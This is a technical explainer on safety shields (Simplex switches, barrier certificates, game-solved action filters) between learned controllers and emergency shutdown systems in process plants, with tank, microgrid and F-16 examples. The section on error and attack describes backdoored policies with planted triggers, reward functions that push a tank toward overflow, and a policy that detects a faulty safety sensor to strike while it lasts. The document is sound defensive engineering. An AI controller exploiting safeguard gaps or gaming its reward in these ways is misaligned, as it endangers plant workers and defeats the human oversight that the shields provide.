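# Safety shields between learned controllers and safety instrumented systems

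## Control, protection and learned controllers in a process plant

Process plants, such as refineries, gas plants, chemical works and paper mills, make their products by moving, heating, reacting and separating fluids, often around the clock. They use two kinds of automation, control to keep the process near its targets and protection to stop it when control has failed. Engineers keep the two apart, with separate sensors, computers and valves. An international standard, IEC 61511, sets out how to design and maintain the protective part.

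Traditionally, engineers wrote the control rules and could read them. Since 2022, a few plants have used controllers produced by training to operate some of their valves. It is hard to check in advance everything such a controller might do, so researchers have proposed adding another layer around it, called a shield. A shield is anything that blocks, corrects or replaces the learned controller's commands at runtime, before the emergency shutdown system has to act.

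Researchers and engineers disagree about how useful a shield is. Researchers in runtime assurance, who study how to supervise untrusted software while it runs, offer proofs. Functional safety engineers, who work under IEC 61511, ask how often the shield fails and what it shares with the equipment around it. Security engineers assume an attacker is looking for a gap in it.

### The layers, from the inside out

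The innermost safeguard is the design of the process itself, such as a vessel strong enough for the pressure or a stock of hazardous liquid no bigger than necessary. The next layer is the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that keeps a plant running, which is not built to safety system rules. It consists of control loops. In each loop, a sensor takes a measurement, such as a level, and a controller compares the reading with a target and moves a valve. Most loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the valve's movement from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sets targets for the PID loops.

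When a reading passes a limit, it triggers an alarm, and an operator has to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act in time.

The next layer is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which acts without waiting for an operator. It is a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state, usually by shutting part of it down. It uses the same types of components as the BPCS, but dedicates them to this purpose. Outside the SIS are mechanical protections that contain no software, such as a relief valve, which opens when pressure overcomes a spring, and a bund (a wall around a tank), which holds spills. The emergency services come after these.

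Power grids, which IEC 61511 does not cover, have a comparable arrangement. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, regardless of commands from the control room or its optimising software.

### Putting a number on protection

A safety instrumented function (SIF) is a single task of the SIS, such as closing an inlet valve on high level. It includes everything the task needs, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, and it fails if any essential part fails.

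A SIF rarely has to act, so hours of trouble-free running are a poor measure of its reliability. A valve may stand open for two years before it has to close once. Engineers therefore measure reliability per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs a protection layer. A protection layer is a safeguard that engineers credit with reducing the frequency of an accident. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the layer fails on such an occasion, and its inverse is the risk reduction factor. A layer with a PFD of 0.01 fails on one demand in a hundred, so its risk reduction factor is 100.

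The safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a SIF must be. Each step up cuts the permitted PFD by a factor of ten.

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that face only occasional demands. For a function that works continuously, the grade depends on the rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 2 means between one per million hours and one per ten million hours. IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, requires evidence against systematic faults as well as a low enough failure rate. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification, design or software that are present from the start. The grade applies to a function as a whole, and the term "SIL 2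 software" is imprecise because software cannot measure a level or close a valve on its own.

How does a plant decide which grade a function needs? The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one cause and one consequence at a time and multiplies the frequency of the cause by the PFD of each independent layer that stands in between:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

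In an invented example, a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, and an operator who gets the alarm fails to stop the accident one time in ten. Without a SIF, the accident would happen once in a hundred years. If the company tolerates it once in 50,000 years, the SIF has to make it 500 times rarer, which requires a PFD of 0.002, in the SIL 2 band.

That calculation is correct only if the layers are independent. Suppose the alarm and the SIF share one level sensor, and that sensor accounts for half of the SIF's PFD, so that it is stuck on one demand in a thousand. A stuck sensor then disables both the alarm and the SIF, and the accident happens about once in 9,000 years, although the multiplication still gives 50,000. When one cause disables two or more layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

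### What a learned controller does

A learned controller is a trained control policy that sends commands to a plant. At each step, it takes in measurements and computes an output such as a valve position. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out commands, normally on a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. The function might add points for product within specification and subtract points for wasted steam. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the score. Engineers choose the reward and build the simulator, but they do not write the rule that computes outputs from measurements.

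Learned software varies in how much authority it has over the plant. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three arrangements. In the weakest, the software suggests a target and an operator decides whether to use it. In the next, the software enters the target itself, and an existing control loop still moves the valve. In the strongest, the software sets the valve directly. Much of what vendors sell as AI for plants only makes recommendations. For example, the five agents that Emerson (2026) announced in July for power and water plants work out why a turbine start-up has stalled, or sort a flood of alarms, and then recommend an action to the operator, who can reject it if it is wrong. But when a learned controller closes the loop, no operator checks its actions before they take effect, so a shield might be useful there.

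### Plants where one already closes the loop

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, was the first to let an AI set its valves directly for an extended period, according to Yokogawa's own survey. The plant belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The AI controls a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Rain, snow and sudden temperature changes disturb the column too much for PID or APC to handle, so operators had been setting two valves by hand.

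Preparation took about a year and a half. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller on it with FKDPP, an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers then compared the controller's output with past operating data, including in situations where problems had occurred. In the live-data trial that followed, the controller only proposed valve positions, which operators typed in, according to Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*. Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. For safety, the plant relied on its existing interlocks, its links to the emergency shutdown equipment and a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

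The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the two companies announced the controller's formal adoption. By then it had run the column for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual operation.

Staff at the plant have been relaxed about the risk, citing its safety instrumentation and their ability to "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation" (the DCS, or distributed control system, is the plant's BPCS). The operators took longer to become comfortable. During the 35 days, several of them telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa presents this as nervousness that passed, and that may well be right. But a fault would also appear in the control room as unfamiliar valve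 movements, and an experienced operator had no quick way to tell whether the controller was faulty or working properly.

The Yokkaichi record provides little evidence about safety. It comes from the vendor and its customer, and their accounts give no count of alarms, interlock trips or occasions when somebody took the controller out of service. Even if the controller gave no dangerous commands that year, one such year would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above roughly three a year. The accounts also seem to conflict on whether the controller changed after a shutdown, which matters for any proof. Yokogawa reports that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to the later case study, a new, more stable version started up after the spring 2022 shutdown. The accounts may describe different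 shutdowns, but either way, both the plant and the policy can change after somebody has written a safety argument for an earlier version.

The second case is larger. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where liquid amine washes acid gases out of natural gas. The company trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement gives no running time, so the length of operation can't yet be compared with the year at Yokkaichi. As at Yokkaichi, the agents work through the existing control system to keep the benefit of its safety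 functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact.

Learned control has since become an off-the-shelf product. Yokogawa's press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a new version of CENTUM, the control system in both plants, on sale since 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) places the learned controller inside the field control station, the computer that also runs the ordinary loops. This is a weak source, a news item that software wrote and nobody reviewed before publication. If it is correct, operators would follow the learned controller on their usual screens, like any PID loop. The location would matter a great deal, because the learned controller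 would share a machine with the conventional one that is supposed to take over from it.

None of these accounts describes a separate layer that checks each of the learned controller's commands. The interlocks come closest, since an interlock can block an action when certain conditions do not hold. The other safeguard is an operator with a stop button.

### A tank, and where the shield sits

A single tank shows how the parts fit together. Liquid enters through a pipe with two valves in series. The learned controller moves the first, the control valve, to keep the level near a target. The second belongs to the SIS and is normally open. The tank overflows at 10.0 m, and the SIS closes its valve when its own sensor reads 9.5 m. The level rises by at most 0.2 m per minute, and either valve takes 1.5 minutes to stop the rise.

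In the worst case, the level reaches 9.5 m while rising at its full speed of 0.2 m/min, and the inflow continues undiminished until the SIS valve has shut. The level rises another 1.5 min × 0.2 m/min = 0.3 m and stops at 9.8 m. Without the SIS, it would reach the rim in 2.5 minutes, so the margin is 1 minute, or 0.2 m. That margin has to cover everything the calculation leaves out, such as a slow valve or a sensor that reads low. If the SIS sensor reads 0.2 m too low, the valve starts to close at a true level of 9.7 m and the liquid rises exactly to the rim.

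The shield belongs between the learned controller and the SIS. It receives each command and the level reading before the command reaches the control valve, and either lets the command through or replaces it. The two dominant designs are the Simplex switch, which hands the whole plant to a simple, verified fallback controller when the level gets too close to the edge of its safe range, and the action filter, which replaces only the unsafe command and leaves the learned controller in charge. An intervention is any override of the learned controller by the shield.

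In the tank, a shield succeeds if it closes the control valve early enough to stop the level below 9.5 m. This avoids a demand on the SIS and the resulting shutdown, which would cost money and require a restart that carries its own risks. The SIS works the same way with or without a shield, and regardless of what sent the last command to the control valve, because it uses its own level reading and its own valve. The shield in this layout has no valve of its own, so it cannot stop the level from rising if the control valve jams open.

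### Error and attack

So far nothing depends on why a learned controller might send a bad command. Much of the disagreement about shields does.

An erroneous policy is a learned controller that makes mistakes without seeking harm. For example, it may leave a control valve open when it should throttle it, because the simulator never included a cold night with a half-blocked outlet. An adversarial policy is a learned controller whose commands are aimed at causing harm. It may send the same command as an erroneous policy, but the timing of the command and its relation to weak spots in the protection differ.

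A policy can become adversarial in several ways, and each breaks a different assumption. A figure in *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, shows the many handoffs involved in building and deploying an FKDPP model. Two years of historical plant data go to an online service, which builds a simulator from the data and trains a control model on it. The finished model then goes to a dedicated station at the customer's site.

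The plant relies on the model in that station being the one its engineers tested. That is no longer the case if somebody has tampered with the weights, the numbers that make up the policy, in storage or in transit. To guard against this, the engineers sign the tested model cryptographically, as is common with other software, and the station loads only a model that passes the signature check.

A signature does not protect against a fault that was already present when the engineers signed. Someone with access to the training data or code can plant a trigger, so that the policy generally behaves well but acts harmfully when a particular pattern appears in its inputs. This breaks the assumption that good behaviour in tests carries over to operation, because the testers will probably not have thought to include the trigger. Defence therefore has to begin earlier, with control over who can access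 the data and code, and with records good enough to repeat the training from a clean copy.

An intruder who hijacks the computer running the policy can send other commands in the policy's name, even if the policy itself is sound. The remedy is to disconnect that computer from every network it does not need, and to run whatever checks its commands on separate hardware. The arrangement that Le Fil IA describes would matter because an intruder in a shared station controls both the learned controller and the ordinary loops.

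The last way needs no intruder. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor whose group helped to develop FKDPP, said when ENEOS adopted it that the key to reinforcement learning is the design of the reward function. If the reward for the tank increases with stored volume and has no penalty for a spill, it rewards harm. A policy trained on it pushes the level towards the rim, where the score is higher, and keeps pushing wherever a safeguard fails. The designer has certainly made a mistake, but in operation the policy's commands steadily push the plant towards the accident, so for shield design it belongs with the adversarial cases. The assumption that fails is that the score measures what the plant is meant to achieve. Engineers can defend against this by including the hazards explicitly in the reward and having people outside the design team review it before training starts.

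Suppose the SIS level sensor reads 0.3 m low for one week in the year, until a technician finds the fault. During that week the SIS would close its valve too late. With an erroneous policy, the tank would overflow only if the policy made its worst mistake that week, which has about a one in fifty chance if mistakes fall at random. An adversarial policy that receives both level readings can compare them to detect the fault and act while it lasts, so the one in fifty chance no longer applies.

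## The case for switching to a verified fallback controller

Runtime-assurance researchers argue that if a small, verified part of the control system can always take over in time, the plant stays safe whatever the learned controller commands, even if it chooses when to issue unsafe commands. Engineers then don't have to determine whether the learned controller is sound, mistaken or hostile.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, developed with colleagues in the 1990s. It began as a way to upgrade the software of a running control system (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*). Engineers could try out a new controller while an older, simpler one stood ready to take over. In a 2001 article, Sha named the principle "using simplicity to control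 complexity", meaning that complex software runs the system within limits enforced by a component simple enough to verify.

A Simplex architecture has four parts. The untrusted controller, here the learned one, runs the plant nearly all the time. The fallback controller computes its own command at every step. It only has to keep the plant within its limits, so it can be slow or waste steam. The monitor checks the plant's state and the learned controller's proposed command, and the switch sends one of the two commands to the valve. Engineers verify the fallback, the monitor and the switch, but assume nothing about the learned controller.

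This division of labour suits software that keeps changing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the verification does not get harder as the learned controller gets more complex, and does not have to be repeated when that controller changes. If the Yokkaichi controller did change after a shutdown, a proof about the old policy would no longer have applied, but a proof about a fallback would still have held as long as the column had not changed.

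### The switching condition

A monitor that waits until the plant reaches a limit will usually switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to switch while the plant is still in the safe set. In a Simplex design, this is the set of states from which the particular fallback can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, so a weaker fallback has a smaller safe set.

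*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a ground rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover stops within a distance of v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. A state is in the safe set if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

Let x be the current state, u the command that the learned controller proposes, f(x, u) the state that a model predicts one step later, and S the safe set. The monitor lets the command through only if

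f(x, u) ∈ S

and if the plant breaks no limit on the way there. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the plant is still in S.

Suppose the plant starts in S. At each step, either the command passes the test and the next state is in S, or the fallback acts and, by definition, keeps the plant in S. The plant therefore never leaves S. This proof holds for every possible u, whether u comes from a good policy, a badly trained one or an intruder.

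For the tank, the fallback only has to close the control valve. The level can rise another 0.3 m while that valve closes, as it can with the SIS valve, so the fallback must start at or below 9.5 − 0.3 = 9.2 m to avoid a demand on the SIS.

The monitor checks at intervals, so it has to switch slightly earlier. If it checks every six seconds, the level can rise 0.02 m between checks, so it must switch at 9.18 m. At 9.17 m, the monitor still allows a command to keep the inlet open, because the level will be no higher than 9.19 m at the next check, but at 9.19 m it rejects the same command. These figures don't allow for a slow valve or a sensor that reads low, so a real design would add a margin.

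These figures also assume that the level is rising at its maximum rate. If it is rising at only 0.1 m/min, closing the valve adds 0.15 m, and a monitor that measured the rate could delay the switch until about 9.35 m. A more cautious boundary means the switch more often interrupts a controller that was operating safely. Much of the research on Simplex is about moving the boundary outwards without losing the proof of safety.

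Phan and colleagues list three ways to run the test. The monitor can shrink the safe set by the largest possible one-step change in the state, which is how 9.2 m became 9.18 m. It can simulate the plant for one step, if the model is deterministic. Or it can compute every state the plant might reach within the step, which allows for uncertainty but takes more computation.

### Barrier certificates and the microgrid experiment

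A tank's safe set can be calculated by hand. Most plants have many interacting variables, so engineers need a more general way to describe the set. One option is a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the fallback is in control. The states where h is positive then form a safe set. For the tank, h could be 9.5 m minus the peak level the tank would reach if the fallback took over now. With the level at 9.0 m and full inflow, the peak would be 9.3 m, so h is 0.2 m.

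Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, showed how to derive the switching condition from h automatically. Their monitor estimates what h will be one step ahead, using a Taylor polynomial, and subtracts λ, an upper bound on the error of that estimate. It switches if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

or if the state is so close to the edge of its normal range that the error bound might stop being valid during the step. The proof shows that this condition catches every command that could lead out of the safe set. At runtime the monitor only has to evaluate a polynomial, with between 41 and 92 terms in their examples.

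They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning regulated the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a simple type long established in power systems. In normal runs, the neural network was clearly better. In the simplest of the three configurations, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback, and the switch never acted.

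The researchers then attacked the network. In each of the three configurations, a search algorithm started from 100,000 states and looked for adversarial inputs, meaning states in which the network gives a dangerous command although it behaves well in very similar ones. The search found 8, 6 and 5 such inputs. All 19 led to a voltage outside the limit when the network ran alone, but none did with the Simplex switch, which returned control to the network each time.

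The switch also did not act much earlier than necessary. When the researchers substituted a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, the switch acted after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps. Each step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the switch acted about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred.

The experiment is good evidence that the software does what the mathematics requires, but it covered only nineteen cases, and the search looked for weaknesses in the network, not in the switch or its model. For all other inputs, the evidence is the proof, which applies to a simplified model of the microgrid. The researchers compared that model with the more detailed simulator they used for testing. In the grid-connected configuration, the voltages differed by at most 0.4 volts, while the switch left an average margin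 of 2.3 volts, so the mismatch was harmless there. However, the researchers did not test the system on a physical microgrid, and the proof does not yet cover noise or other uncertainty in the plant's behaviour.

### Where the fallback's proof comes from

Everything so far assumes that somebody has verified the fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex take this for granted, even though none of the guarantees hold without it. Verification is difficult because the analysis has to overestimate the set of states the plant might reach. These overestimates add up over time, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe fallback is safe, or may prove it only for a small set of states.

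One approach is to start with a small set of states proven safe and extend it during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the fallback takes over. The software then tries to prove that the fallback could have kept the plant safe from the state the command would have led to. If the proof succeeds, that state joins the safe set, and the switch will not intervene there again. If it fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set. This focuses computation on the states that the learned controller actually approaches, and the number of new proofs should fall over time. The drawback is that the boundary of the switch changes while the plant is running, so engineers who approve it have to approve the method of proof as well as a fixed set of limits.

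*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. The fallback may be a neural network, and it may be wrong. At each step it proposes a sequence of commands, beginning with the learned controller's chosen command. The monitor simulates the sequence, or computes all the states it could lead to, and accepts it only if the plant would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards. It then carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the next proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the stored sequence.

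For the tank, a suitable sequence would be to apply the learned controller's command for six seconds, then close the valve and keep it closed. The monitor would accept this sequence at 9.17 m but reject it at 9.19 m. It would then close the valve, because that is the next command in the stored sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues prove in their safety theorem that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe stored sequence and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every sequence would meet this condition, so they add a transparency theorem. They prove that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

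In one of their simulations, neural networks steered groups of up to 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, while the Black-Box version kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart. The proof of safety now depends on the monitor and its model being correct, and the monitor has to do much more work between commands.

The most recent approach tries to get a large safe set without doing that work at runtime. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) verify several fallback controllers at design time, each for many narrow ranges of conditions. During operation, the monitor assembles the safe set for the current conditions and picks the fallback best able to recover. They tested this on a real wheeled robot with a learned controller trained to imitate examples, and the robot stayed safe even when they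 injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. For a tank that needs a decision every six seconds, the monitor would have more than a thousand times as long as its slowest decision took.

### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the traditional design never hands control back to the learned controller once the fallback has taken over. That is safe, but after a single mistake the plant loses all the benefit of the learned controller until somebody resets the system.

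Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the state allows is not much better. On the tank, the fallback would close the valve, the level would fall slightly, the learned controller would open the valve again, and the two would keep alternating at the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual solution, a latched switch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. For example, the level might have to fall to 8.5 m, or an operator might have to look at the problem and return control by hand.

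Mixing the two controllers' commands gradually would also avoid abrupt changes, but Jäger and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove safe because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it.

Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, automatically returns control to the learned controller. The monitor first simulates that controller for a number of steps and returns control only if no further switch to the fallback would be needed in that time. A simpler version waits until the state is far enough from the boundary. Neither rule weakens the safety proof, because the original switching condition still applies to every command after control returns.

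Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback runs the plant. The network continues to compute commands, but the plant doesn't receive them. A simulator predicts their effects, and the training algorithm penalises commands that would have taken the plant out of the safe set. Damare and colleagues used this approach on the microgrid. The retrained networks still failed on some of the adversarial inputs under the quickest return rule, but on none when the rule kept the fallback in charge somewhat longer.

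Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training policies to balance a pendulum. In one, the software replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the policy on the replacement. In the other, it penalised the dangerous command and ended the attempt. After a million training steps, they started the policies from 1,000 random positions. Every run of the policies trained on replacements included a dangerous command, and no run of the penalised policies did. A policy may therefore come to depend on a shield that silently corrects its mistakes during training. However, penalties also train the policy on where the switch acts, which is a risk if the policy is adversarial.

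### Assuming malware in the controller

Simplex started as protection against faulty software, but its proof covers any command, so it should also work against hostile software. This is true only if the hostile software cannot interfere with the monitor, the fallback or the switch. In early designs, all three ran on the same computer as the complex controller, so an intruder who took over its operating system could have disabled them.

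*S3A* (Mohan, Bak, Sha and colleagues, 2012) used a fallback controller to protect against malware. It followed the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to damage the motors they drove and hid the change from operators. The design was meant to work even if malware had administrator rights on the complex controller. That controller ran on an ordinary Linux computer, while the monitor, fallback and switch ran on an FPGA, a separate chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The sensors and motor connected to the FPGA, so the Linux computer could only propose commands.

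The researchers added a second check, based on timing. Control software tends to do the same thing at every step, so each step takes almost exactly the same time. In their test, which involved balancing a pendulum, the control program took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds per step. The chip handed control to the fallback if the program took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds. It therefore detected extra code within 5.7 microseconds, whereas a monitor that tracked only the pendulum took 100 milliseconds to detect a problem. The test malware was only a loop of additional arithmetic, so the test shows how fast the check is but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to evade. If an intruder did evade it, the ordinary Simplex monitor would still be running.

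Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor in any Simplex design protects only against hazards specified in advance. Their monitor would have let Stuxnet's commands through if it had not been checking motor speed. The tank has the same gap because its safe set covers only the level, so commands that wear out the valve through constant movement would all pass. The design assumes that the list of hazards is complete. Engineers can guard against omissions by doing a thorough hazard study before they define the safe set, then setting a limit for each hazard, such as a maximum number of valve movements per hour.

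Robots and vehicles often have no room or power to spare for a second computer, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They run both parts on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the monitor and fallback run in the other, which also controls the sensors and motors. They tested this design on a pendulum and a rover. Its isolation depends on the hypervisor having no exploitable flaw, whereas S3A's depends on physically separate hardware.

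A process plant usually has cabinet space for another computer, so it has little reason to accept the weaker protection of running both controllers on one machine. If Le Fil IA is right that CENTUM now runs the learned controller in the same station as the ordinary loops, a fallback in that station would need at least a hypervisor to isolate it from the learned controller. Even on separate computers, the two controllers would still use the same sensors and valve.

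Some of the newest work deliberately passes information between the safety layer and the learned layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Sha, applies this idea to self-driving cars. When the safety layer rejects an action, it first sends the violated limits back to the learned layer, which proposes another action. The safety layer overrides the learned layer only if the second proposal also fails. Allowing a second proposal does not reduce safety, because both proposals must pass the same check.

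Their other, bolder change lets the safety layer use some results from the learned layer, which certification standards forbid. For example, it may use the learned layer's lane detection because, they argue, lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. But their definition lets two functions count as independent even if both take input from the same camera. A dirty lens would then affect both, which a functional safety engineer would call a common-cause failure.

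Simplex has become the default proposal for newer kinds of learned component. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. They combine testing, verification and explicit models of the surroundings, and add a Simplex switch as the last safeguard because they expect the other measures to miss some failures.

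### The record in aviation

The best practical evidence for the idea comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the American F-16 fighter in autumn 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

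In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues explain how the designers got pilots to accept the system. The designers ranked its requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and then prevent collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off, so the designers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time than that to spare does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot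 would already have acted.

Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98%, without defining it. If this means that the system fails on one demand in fifty, its PFD is 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band, so it would be a valuable safeguard but far from a guarantee.

Aviation also has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, which covers unmanned aircraft. The first version followed the Simplex design and provided for several recovery functions, and the second also allowed designs that filter commands. The standard gives developers a possible way to certify a controller that they could not certify on its own. It does not apply to process plants, which have no comparable standard for shields.

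### What does not carry over to plants

An F-16 recovers in seconds, using a manoeuvre that every pilot knows and that engineers have tested thoroughly. A chemical reactor or a distillation column can take hours to reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that the forecast of a recovery becomes less accurate as the recovery gets longer. If a model misjudges a reactor's cooling rate by 0.1°C per minute, the error is 0.15°C over a 1.5-minute recovery but 18°C over three hours, which could easily be the difference between a safe reactor and a runaway reaction. Engineers can widen the margin to allow for this error, but doing so shrinks the safe set, perhaps until the learned controller has hardly any room to improve on the old one.

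The 1.5-second threshold does not transfer either. On the tank it would correspond to 5 mm of level, and a small sensor error would erase that margin. Auto GCAS also stays inactive when one of its supporting systems fails, because an unnecessary manoeuvre could kill the pilot. In a plant, a monitor that loses its level reading should usually do the opposite and hand the tank to the fallback, since it can no longer check whether the learned controller is safe.

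A fallback may also be hard to find. At Yokkaichi, the company turned to a learned controller because PID and APC could not handle the column's disturbances. A fallback for that column would have an easier task, since it would only have to keep pressures and levels within limits, not make good butadiene. But someone would still have to design it and prove that it works from every state in which the learned controller might leave the column, including during heavy rain.

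Fallbacks on connected plant units can also conflict. When the fallback closes the tank's inlet, the level in the vessel upstream may start to rise. If that vessel has a Simplex switch too, its fallback may try to open the same valve. Designers of collision avoidance systems have met this problem with aircraft that have to avoid the ground and each other at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues report that a combined system can find better manoeuvres than separate ones, but with a large increase in cost and time.

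A slow plant does give the monitor plenty of time to calculate and an operator time to step in. But Black-Box Simplex also needs a stored sequence of commands that remains safe forever, which is easy to find if the system can stop, land or, like the tank, close its inlet. It is harder to find for a reactor that produces its own heat, because the reactor stays dangerous after the feed has stopped. Until it has cooled, the fallback needs cooling water, electricity and working valves, possibly for hours, and a proof that the reactor will stay safe has to assume that none of them fails in that time.

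## The case for filtering every command

An action filter can interrupt production less than a Simplex switch does. If the learned controller commands too much inflow to the tank, the filter can reduce the inflow without shutting the valve, so the tank keeps filling.

A filter is meant to provide the same guarantee as a Simplex design, but it needs a way to tell which commands are still safe in the current state rather than a complete fallback controller. Engineers can identify the safe commands by solving a game in advance, by capping how fast the plant may approach a limit, or by computing a new backup plan at every step.

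### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought the game method to reinforcement learning from formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Every second, the learned controller chooses whether the valve should be open or closed, aiming to save heating energy.

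Engineers start with an abstract model that lists a finite set of situations and everything that could happen next in each. For the tank, the model covers the level, the valve and the ranges of flow. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which doesn't affect safety. The model can be crude, but it has to include everything the real tank might do.

They then write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, such as "the level is always below 100" or "if the valve closes, it stays closed for the next two steps". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the history the rule depends on, which here is how long ago the valve last moved.

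Combining the model with the automaton gives a two-player game, which has 602 states for this tank. One player represents the environment and picks any change in level that the model permits. The other picks the valve position and loses as soon as the tank breaks the rule.

The winning region is the set of states from which the second player can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. Software finds it by removing every state that breaks the rule, then repeatedly removing any state from which the environment could force the game into a removed state, until no such states remain. The winning region corresponds to the safe set in a Simplex design, but it is as large as the model allows because it does not depend on a particular fallback.

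In each winning state, the shield allows every command that is certain to lead to another winning state. On the hot-water tank, the valve must therefore not open above 93 litres. Once open, it has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out, taking the level from 93 litres to 99 or from 94 to 100. When the level is low, an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain away before a closed valve may open again.

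The shield can give the learned controller a list of allowed commands to choose from, or it can check the chosen command and replace it if necessary. Checking the chosen command also works with a controller trained without a shield.

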